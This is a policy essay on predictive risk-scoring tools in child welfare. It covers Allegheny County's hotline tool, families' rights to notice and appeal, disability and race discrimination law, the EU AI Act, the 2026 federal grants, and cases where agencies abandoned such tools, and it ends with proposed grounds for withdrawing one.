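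A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, so a hearing before the screening decision is unrealistic. Advance notice could give someone who is hurting a child time to hide evidence or pressure the child to keep quiet. The investigator could instead give the family a notice at the first visit, and a reviewer outside the hotline could answer a challenge within, say, ten days. Investigations can last 60 days, so a successful challenge could still end one early, and the correction would keep the mistake out of the family's next score. Families whose referrals the county closes have scores too, but they are harder to notify safely because a violent partner could learn from a letter about a closed report that someone had called.

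The workload looks manageable. The county received 11,751 GPS referrals in 2017, and under the tool's first version it investigated about 41% of such referrals. At that rate, it would send roughly 4,800 notices a year. If 5% of those families asked for a review, the county would have 240 to answer, or about one each working day.

The US Constitution may not require agencies to tell families about a risk score or let them challenge it. Its due process rules apply when the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Removing a child clearly qualifies, but an investigation alone may not. When the rules do apply, courts use the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the government's interest.

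### What agencies disclose

*A Parent's Handbook* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2022) explains parents' rights once the agency is involved with them, but has no entry on the screening tool. It says parents have a right to know why the agency is involved and can request a copy of a report to the state hotline, with confidential parts removed. The agency's web page about the tool has nothing on seeing, correcting or appealing a score.

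| What a family needs | What Allegheny County offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| To know that a score exists | A public web page and technical reports | A notice to the family |
| To see the records behind it | Inspection of records through a lawyer, and a published list of the model's items | The score, and which records raised it |
| To correct errors | Error reports from staff, and deletion of old unfounded reports | A way for parents to dispute what the model used |
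| To get an answer | A complaints line, and appeals against some later decisions | An appeal against the score or the decision to investigate |

Parents can appeal the agency's decision to open a case, the family plan that sets out what they must do, and a formal finding of abuse. Under the tool's first version, about 39% of GPS investigations led to an open case, so most investigated families had none of these decisions to appeal.

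Courts cannot see the score either. There is a good argument for this, since a judge might treat a 19 out of 20 as evidence that a parent is dangerous, when it is only a prediction from records. But without the score, a parent's lawyer cannot show that a wrong score helped start the case. The county could give the score to the parent and the lawyer while barring its own staff from citing it as evidence of maltreatment.

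The county's rule that caseworkers should not know the score may not always hold in practice. In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, says a caseworker told two clients, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If Frank's second-hand account is right, the caseworker may have seen the score, guessed it, or meant the separate risk assessment that the state requires. A parent with no access to the score cannot find out which of these happened.

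Other agencies seem to disclose little more. Anjana Samant, an ACLU lawyer who has investigated these tools, told the ABA Journal that the ACLU knew of no agency that gives investigated parents or their lawyers the score. Oregon did not share scores from its hotline tool. Larimer County, Colorado, told the Associated Press in 2022 that it planned to share scores if it went ahead with its own tool, and a manager there called withholding them unethical.

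A score without an explanation would have been of little use to Larimer's families, and the county could not easily have provided one. A spokeswoman said in 2023 that the county did not have details of the variables and weights because they were part of the developers' code. The director of Los Angeles County's agency could not explain how its tool worked either, according to *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, an Associated Press story in Youth Today. The developers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, replied that they publish a description of the data fields and methods for every model in full use. Those descriptions help researchers, but a parent needs to know which fields applied to their family.

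### The Justice Department inquiry

In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that lawyers in the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division were examining whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against disabled people. Several people had filed complaints the previous autumn, according to WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), and two sources said the department's lawyers had urged the complainants to file. The complaints concerned the tool's data, which at various times had included diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and receipt of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that many disabled people receive.

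The county said it had not heard from the department. It defended the data as useful for predicting removals and said disabled parents might well need extra support and services. The second argument would be stronger if a high score led directly to an offer of help instead of an investigation.

Frank filed one of the complaints for Andrew and Lauren Hackney. The county had taken their baby daughter into foster care in November 2021 after a hospital treated her for dehydration. The Hackneys suspected that the tool had singled them out because of their disabilities, but they couldn't check because officials would not disclose any score.

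The tool may have made little difference in their case. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) describes the couple's disability discrimination lawsuit against the county and does not mention the tool. According to the suit, the report to the state hotline stated that both parents had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often to feed the baby. A screener would have known about the disabilities without any score. The suit also alleges that the investigator recorded two or three feeds a day when members of the household took turns giving six to nine. If so, the Hackneys needed a way to correct the investigator's notes at least as much as a way to challenge the score.

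Frank told the ABA Journal that the department formally opened its investigation in February 2023. The department has declined to comment, and no finding, settlement or closure seems to be public. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (June 2026) describes the matter only as it stood in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Civil Rights Group Probes Depleted DOJ Oversight of Local Police* (2026) reports that the division has lost about 75% of its career lawyers since January 2025. Those losses make a long investigation of one county's software less likely, but they don't show that the department has dropped this one.

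### Disability law

Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act bars state and local government bodies from excluding disabled people from their services or discriminating against them because of a disability. The Justice Department has applied it to Allegheny County in a separate dispute about detention, which the county settled without admitting liability. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act imposes similar duties on recipients of federal money, including child-welfare agencies. A 2024 regulation under Section 504 bars these agencies from acting on stereotypes or generalisations about disabled parents.

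Robyn Powell, a law professor who specialises in the rights of disabled parents, argues that the ADA rules out screening criteria that point to people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein replies that every child-welfare risk assessment she knows of, on paper or by computer, considers parents' mental health and substance use. Even if that is true, the practice could still be unlawful.

The harder legal question is whether a risk score counts as a generalisation. The ADA's regulations let public bodies impose safety requirements if they are based on actual risks, not speculation or stereotypes. In Arizona, the Justice Department found that the state's agency had delayed returning a child because of general worries about a mother with autism and ADHD, rather than anything specific she had done. A model that raises a family's score because a parent once used mental health services also relies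 on something other than the parent's conduct. The county could answer that the link between using these services and removals has been measured, and that an investigator then looks at the actual family.

The measured link may partly reflect how caseworkers treated disabled parents in the past, and the ACLU audit weakens any claim that the county needs the data. It is unclear how a court would rule. Whatever the ruling on the score, the agency would still have to make reasonable modifications for a disabled parent, such as explaining an investigation in simpler language.

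### Race and disparate impact

A race discrimination claim would be harder to bring. The Constitution's equal protection clause requires proof that the county intended to treat Black parents worse, which a family would struggle to provide because the tool leaves out race. The more natural claim is disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice burdens one group more without sufficient justification. Evidence for that claim could include the ACLU audit's estimate of the racial gap under the high-risk protocol.

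Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars race discrimination in federally funded programmes, and federal agencies wrote regulations under it that cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under those regulations, so families depend on the government to enforce them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations.

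Much of the federal money for child welfare comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which has a separate Title VI regulation, so the Justice Department's change did not by itself alter the rule for a county hotline. But the HHS regulation does little for families if no federal agency enforces it. Race-based cut-offs like Oregon's risk a claim of intentional discrimination instead.

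### The position in Europe

The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public assistance and services among its high-risk uses, but it does not list child-protection screening. A model that selects families for support, as Hello Baby's does, fits that description better than one that selects them for investigation. A European version of the hotline tool might therefore fall outside the category, unless a regulator or court read "services" broadly.

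If a risk tool is classified as a listed high-risk system, an authority that uses it to help make decisions about families must tell them so. Anyone whom such a decision significantly affects can ask for an explanation of the tool's part in it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until December 2027.

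European data protection law gives people the right to see their personal data and have errors corrected, although national laws can restrict it, for example to protect an investigation. It also limits decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Allegheny's staff often override their tool, so a European agency with a similar record could argue that its staff make the decisions.

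### What the 2026 federal grants require

The federal agency ACF, part of HHS, had a chance to set national standards when it offered states and tribes money for predictive models in 2026. It made its case for the models in an issue brief published on 5 March 2026. (An ACF press release from May 2026 dates the brief to March 2025, which conflicts with the brief's own page.) The brief lists smaller disparities and more accountability for decisions among the potential benefits. According to Route Fifty, the brief also calls for transparency about how the tools work.

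*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) sets out the terms of the grants from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF). One objective is to "promote transparency and community trust", and ACF expects grantees to engage families in design and oversight. But the notice does not require an agency to tell a family that a model has scored it, show the family the score or hear an appeal. An agency could meet the objective with public meetings and a web page, as Allegheny largely has.

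The notice names no fairness measure. Grantees must monitor their models over time, which includes two tasks that sound close to a fairness test:

- **Recalibration:** the agency re-examines the relative weights of the model's variables. This is different from checking calibration by group.
- **Thresholds:** the agency evaluates whether its cut-offs suit the jurisdiction and allows staff to override them. It could do this with overall figures alone. If 40% of all flagged children later entered foster care, the cut-off might look reasonable even if the figure were 50% in one group and 30% in another.

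Applicants had to describe their experience with "ethical and equity considerations", including bias mitigation and explainability. The matching item in the scoring criteria, one of nine that share 40 of the 120 available points, leaves out both terms. The evaluation plan was worth 10 points, the same as the bonus for joining A Home for Every Child, a federal initiative to recruit enough foster homes.

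The notice also bars grantees from spending the money on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility activities, including related research, as far as the law and court orders permit. ACF considers compliance when it chooses grantees. The notice does not specify whether comparing a model's error rates by race counts as equity research, or whether testing its effect on disabled parents counts as accessibility research.

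An agency could reasonably decide that neither test does. Both check the model's accuracy, and both help an agency comply with discrimination law, which still binds every grantee. The notice gives accurate, "bias-free" decisions as the purpose of risk assessment, and an agency can't show that its decisions are free of bias without comparing groups. But a cautious lawyer could read "related research" broadly, because a wrong interpretation might put the grant at risk.

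It is unclear how the ten grantees read the restriction. It covers only grant money, so they could pay for fairness audits from another budget. That is realistic for a large state agency, but an agency that funds its model only through the grant may leave the audit out.

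## Deciding whether to build, keep or withdraw the tool

A county that has chosen its proxy, corrected its scores and trained its staff can still decide that it should not score families. Agencies in several countries have stopped using models or shelved them, for reasons ranging from deaths the model failed to predict to a lack of legal permission, but few had said beforehand what would make them stop.

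### The case for a model

Supporters of risk tools first point to problems with the decisions agencies make without them. Researchers have debated how to improve these decisions for more than 70 years, and Hall, a social work researcher, reports that they remain unreliable and inconsistent. Agencies could use manual checklists instead, but in the California comparison described earlier, a checklist identified far fewer of the children who later entered foster care than a trial model did.

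In *Recognize*, a paper from the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity, Brodsky (2026) argues that most failures in child protection are failures to recognise danger. After a child dies, a review often finds old referrals, police calls and emergency-room visits, none of which looked severe alone. A model can combine these records in the time a screener has. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein have called using such tools a moral imperative, according to the Associated Press. On this view, an agency that has the warning signs but does not look at them shares responsibility for the harm that follows.

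The best evidence that the scores reflect real danger comes from hospital records. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* describes the developers' 2020 study of 47,305 Allegheny children. Those in the top 5% of scores had 2.0 hospital visits for abuse-related injuries per 100 children, compared with 0.2 in the bottom half. But the bottom half contains ten times as many children, so the two groups had roughly the same number of visits. The score is useful for deciding whom to look at first, but an agency that looked only at high scorers would miss many injured children.

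Evidence that using a model makes children safer is weaker. Brodsky cites Los Angeles County, where deaths and near-deaths fell by 23% and repeat referrals by about 20%, but gives no counts and no comparison group. If deaths and near-deaths had fallen from 60 to 46, for example, chance could easily explain the drop. Brodsky also writes that independent evaluations found more consistent screening in Allegheny County, but the county's independent evaluation did not find this. The Colorado trial provides stronger evidence, although its estimated reduction in injury admissions has shrunk from 32% in the 2022 version to 21% in the latest one.

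### The case against

Stapleton and colleagues distinguish several kinds of critic. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who wrote about the Allegheny tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018), is among those who consider these models discriminatory and too inaccurate. Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar, makes the more basic objection that child protection is a system that polices families and that its supportive side is largely a veneer. Roberts and J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who has studied predictive analytics at New York City's child-welfare agency, argue that models give agencies new ways to police Black, Indigenous and poor families.

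Some of the supporters' proposals add to the worry about surveillance. Brodsky wants states to keep referrals that they now delete, including ones that screeners closed, because a model can find patterns in them. A neighbour's mistaken call would then stay on a family's record for longer. Erin Dalton, Allegheny's human services director, told the Associated Press in 2022 that the county was considering adding private insurance data to learn more about middle-class families. That could make the records less skewed against poor families, but only by extending surveillance to more people.

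Parents cannot refuse a hotline score, so those whom the tool wrongly flags have no way to avoid the consequences. Some may instead avoid services whose records the tool uses. Robin Frank, the Pittsburgh lawyer, said clients had asked whether the county was watching them because they used public assistance. Dalton opposed giving parents their scores partly because it might discourage them from seeking services. If so, simply knowing about the scoring could discourage them too.

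Critics also object that a model takes effort away from material help. In *Three Roads to Rome?*, Jørgensen, Webb and colleagues (2021) found that predictive tools in New Zealand, England and Denmark all directed attention to the family and away from the conditions it lived in. However, cancelling a model does not by itself give families material help. The objection is strongest when an agency can choose between funding a model and funding that help, as when it decides how to spend a grant.

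### What evidence could settle

If a large trial showed that a tool cut injuries by a fifth and narrowed the racial gap in investigations, critics who think models are inaccurate and discriminatory would have good reason to reconsider. Someone who agreed with Roberts could still object, because they oppose the policing itself, however accurately the system chooses its targets. Likewise, a trial that found no benefit should change a developer's mind about the tool, but not about whether the state should try to find children in danger.

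Several of the disputes are about facts that researchers can measure, such as whether a model finds more injured children than staff do with the same number of investigations, whether racial gaps widen, and whether parents avoid services. But no trial can determine whether a hotline should have access to records from a parent's treatment, or whether protecting one child justifies investigating ten other families.

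The dispute over race is partly about facts and partly about trust. After a roundtable at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Putnam-Hornstein co-wrote a paper that criticised advocates who consider child welfare inherently racist and pointed to racial differences in maltreatment. Maltreatment rates are a matter of fact, but most of the figures come from the agencies whose fairness is in question.

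The most useful missing fact is whether an extra investigation leaves a typical family better or worse off. Roberts's description becomes harder to defend if extra investigations mostly help, but if they mostly harm families, making the tool more accurate cannot justify the ones that find nothing.

Roberts's argument also applies to an agency without a model. Allegheny's screeners investigated Black families more often than White ones long before 2016, and withdrawing the tool would not change their powers. The argument counts against the tool in particular only if the tool makes the agency larger, more intrusive or harder to reform.

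### Decisions after a child's death

Illinois ended its $366,000 Rapid Safety Feedback programme, the Chicago tool that Keddell describes, in December 2017. Software from the non-profit Eckerd Connects and a commercial partner scored children from 1 to 100 on their risk of death or severe injury within two years. The agency's director, Beverly Walker, said it "didn't seem to be predicting much" and had missed the bad cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who died after at least ten investigations, did not have a high score. The software scored more than 4,100 children at 90% or higher, including 369 at 100%, according to Chicago Tribune figures quoted by Miller (2017) in *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program*.

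If those scores were probabilities, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would die or suffer severe injury. Eckerd Connects replied that a score measured only how closely a child matched past cases, and that the wording on the state's portal had been confusing. It blamed errors in the state's data, and pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3% of the cases it had analysed.

Neither Walker's reason nor Eckerd's reply shows whether the tool worked. The agency needed to know what share of all deaths and severe injuries fell within the flagged 3%. If the share was 30%, the tool did ten times better than chance, but officials who heard only about the seven in ten cases it missed would have thought it worthless.

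A child's death in the Japanese prefecture of Mie led to a recommendation to use the software more. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the four-year-old girl had died after the prefecture decided, based on an AI assessment, not to take her into temporary custody. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025), in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment*, give a different sequence of events. In February 2022 a nursery reported suspected abuse, and staff decided against custody because the bruises were slight and the mother seemed willing to accept guidance. They ran the software the next day, and it showed that the prefecture had taken children into custody in 39% of similar past cases. Nobody had updated the figure by the time the girl died 15 months later.

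An official review found no sign that the caseworker or managers had looked at the result on the day they decided. The 39% also measured past practice rather than danger. Mie's two custody centres had a total of 35 places, and Kishimoto and Kudo note that a lack of space often prevents custody. A low figure could therefore partly reflect full centres.

### Decisions after a test

The English pilots had a standard for success before the results came in. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, used three to seven years of data in four local authorities to build models that predicted eight outcomes, such as whether a child would enter care within a year of an assessment. A model counted as a success if its average precision was above 65%. Average precision is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over possible cut-offs.

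CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* reports that none of the 24 models passed. Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four in five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. If 100 of 1,000 children were going to have the outcome, a model with those rates would correctly flag 20 of them, miss the other 80, and wrongly flag 30 children who were not going to have it. Ten models had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers called this an "easy win" that came from recognising the many children who were not at risk.

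The English threshold was strict by American standards. In the test by Chouldechova and colleagues, only about 29% of the flags from the copied Allegheny model were right. The English test used a different measure, but the Allegheny tool would probably have failed it too. Whether 29% is good enough depends partly on how well staff do without the model, which the English figures do not show.

Michael Sanders, who led the research centre, had earlier found promising results in a single borough. After the pilots, he said that anyone who claimed these models worked had to publish the evidence. Of the 129 social workers the centre polled, only 26% supported the most popular use, finding families for early help, and 34% opposed any use. The London borough of Hackney had already dropped a commercial system in 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits". Jørgensen and colleagues found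 that other councils kept developing models regardless.

Japan's national government reached its decision after a smaller test. From 2021 it spent about ¥1 billion on a tool to help staff decide on temporary custody. The tool used about 5,000 past records and 91 items that workers would enter. Ten local governments tried it on 100 past cases. Senior staff thought the score was too low in 41 cases, too high in 13, and given as too wide a range to be useful in 8.

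*Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) describes the tool as incorrect in about 60% of cases, based on how often managers disagreed with its score. Their disagreement does not prove that the score was wrong about a child. There was good reason to believe the managers, though, because the tool recorded whether a child had an injury but not how bad it was. Adding more items would have taken workers too long. The Children and Families Agency concluded in December 2024 that staff were unlikely to use the tool and that it might mislead them, so it postponed the release.

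The test protected families, but it came after most of the money had been spent. Kishimoto and Kudo cite a 2020 survey in which more than 90% of responding child consultation centres were not analysing their own working data. A cheaper study at that point might have shown that the centres were not ready. The agency now plans tools that work from written text, and has budgeted for software to transcribe and summarise interviews. In January 2026 it sought a contractor to introduce AI tools at centres nationwide, according to the Children and Families Agency's *Japanese Government Procurement* (2026).

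### Decisions about consent and law

New Zealand's social development ministry planned to score every newborn for risk and later compare the scores with what happened to the children. Anne Tolley halted the study within weeks of becoming minister in September 2014, though the public did not learn of this until July 2015. Tolley objected that officials would rate babies as high-risk and then not intervene, and said children were "not lab rats". Jørgensen and colleagues, including Keddell, reply that the study would not have withheld help from anyone. They suspect Tolley's party also feared how middle-class voters would react to having their own babies scored.

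Tolley's objection still has some force, because officials who hold a list of babies in likely danger may have a duty to act on it. But an agency that never runs a model silently has to rely on old records or try it first on real decisions. The developers had already tested the model on past births, so the study would mainly have shown whether it still worked on new ones. A ministry could get much of the same information by scoring the most recent children whose outcomes it knows.

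The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe wanted to identify vulnerable children using data such as health, abuse, residence and ethnicity. Its model gave 3,000 points for mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment and 500 for unemployment, according to the Eticas Foundation. AlgorithmWatch reports that the municipality kept developing the model while barred from using it. Work stopped in 2019, after data protection authorities refused permission and the press criticised the project. Jørgensen and colleagues describe this as a pause until the law changes. Neither account mentions a test of accuracy, so the case offers little evidence about whether the model worked. Gladsaxe could have settled the legal question before building anything.

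California spent $195,273 developing a model, then told the Associated Press that its findings on racial equity had led it to stop, but did not describe them. Los Angeles County has since extended its own model to the whole county. Brodsky also reports a statewide launch in Idaho, for hotline screening and the supervision of investigations, but gives no results from it. The 2026 federal grants will probably lead to more launches. In *Beware the algorithm*, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) reviewed 37 studies of predictive analytics in children's services and warned that agencies often adopt the models without enough scrutiny.

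### Grounds for stopping, set in advance

Kishimoto and Kudo argue that before agencies start using a tool, they should decide when and how they would withdraw it. In their account, weak programmes continue in Japan because officials tend to assume that government does not make mistakes, and because cancelling a project can damage a career. Brodsky proposes independent reviews, regular bias checks and public reporting, but does not say what result should end a programme.

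The grounds below draw on the cases above and on problems found in Allegheny County. The numbers are only examples, and an agency would have to publish its own numbers before seeing any results.

| Ground for stopping | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The agency lacks legal authority for a data source | Get written clearance for every source before building the model. Drop any source without it. |
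| The model finds no more harmed children than current practice | Score recent past referrals. Count the children with later hospital injuries whom the model, the checklist and staff each select, with the same number of investigations. Do not launch unless the model finds at least 10% more. |
| Children are no safer | Randomly assign families to decisions with or without the score. Stop if injuries have not fallen by a fixed date. |
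| Decisions become less fair | Every six months, compare investigation rates and missed injuries by race and disability, counting whole households. Stop if a gap is 3 points wider than before launch in two periods running. |
| Scores are wrong | Recalculate 150 randomly chosen scores each quarter from the original records. Suspend the tool if an error moved any family across a cut-off. |
| Flagged families do not get help | Ask families what they need. Stop if fewer than 80% of those who accept a service receive it within 30 days. |
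| Families cannot challenge a score | Count notices and replies. Suspend the tool if more than 5% of challenges go unanswered after ten days. |
| The people affected reject it | Hold a yearly vote of parents, former foster youth and frontline workers whom an outside body selects. |

The trial needs enough children to detect a change in harm. If 10% of children would normally have an injury visit, detecting a fall to 8% takes about 3,200 children in each group, and more once siblings are counted together. A large county could manage that in a year or two, but smaller ones would have to pool their cases. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% in a rarer outcome would take about 35,000 children in each group. Deaths are rarer still, so a county cannot use its death count to judge a tool. After a death, the county should instead check what the score was, who saw it and when, which requires software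 that logs every viewing.

The quarterly score check is much cheaper. If a fault affected 2% of referrals, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected referral. Allegheny's software fault lasted more than two years.

The comparison using past referrals may make staff look less accurate than they were, because investigations can prevent injuries that staff correctly foresaw. Coston and colleagues' methods can adjust for this, but the trial is more reliable.

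Someone outside the agency should apply the rules, since the people who bought a tool have reasons to explain away a bad result. A simple way to do this is to give the tool an expiry date, after which it switches off unless an outside reviewer confirms that it has met every condition. The agency also needs a plan for making decisions once the tool is off. Oregon went back to a checklist. A county that returns to unaided judgement should keep measuring missed injuries and racial gaps, in case they get worse.

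The vote is the only ground in the table that addresses whether the agency should have this power at all. There is some precedent for giving affected people a say. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised and blocked an algorithm meant to predict which children would enter the juvenile justice system. A vote on a child-protection tool has an obvious flaw, because it would be open to parents who are hurting their children but not to young children in danger. Reserving a third of the seats for adults whom an agency removed, or failed to protect, as children would give those young children some representation.
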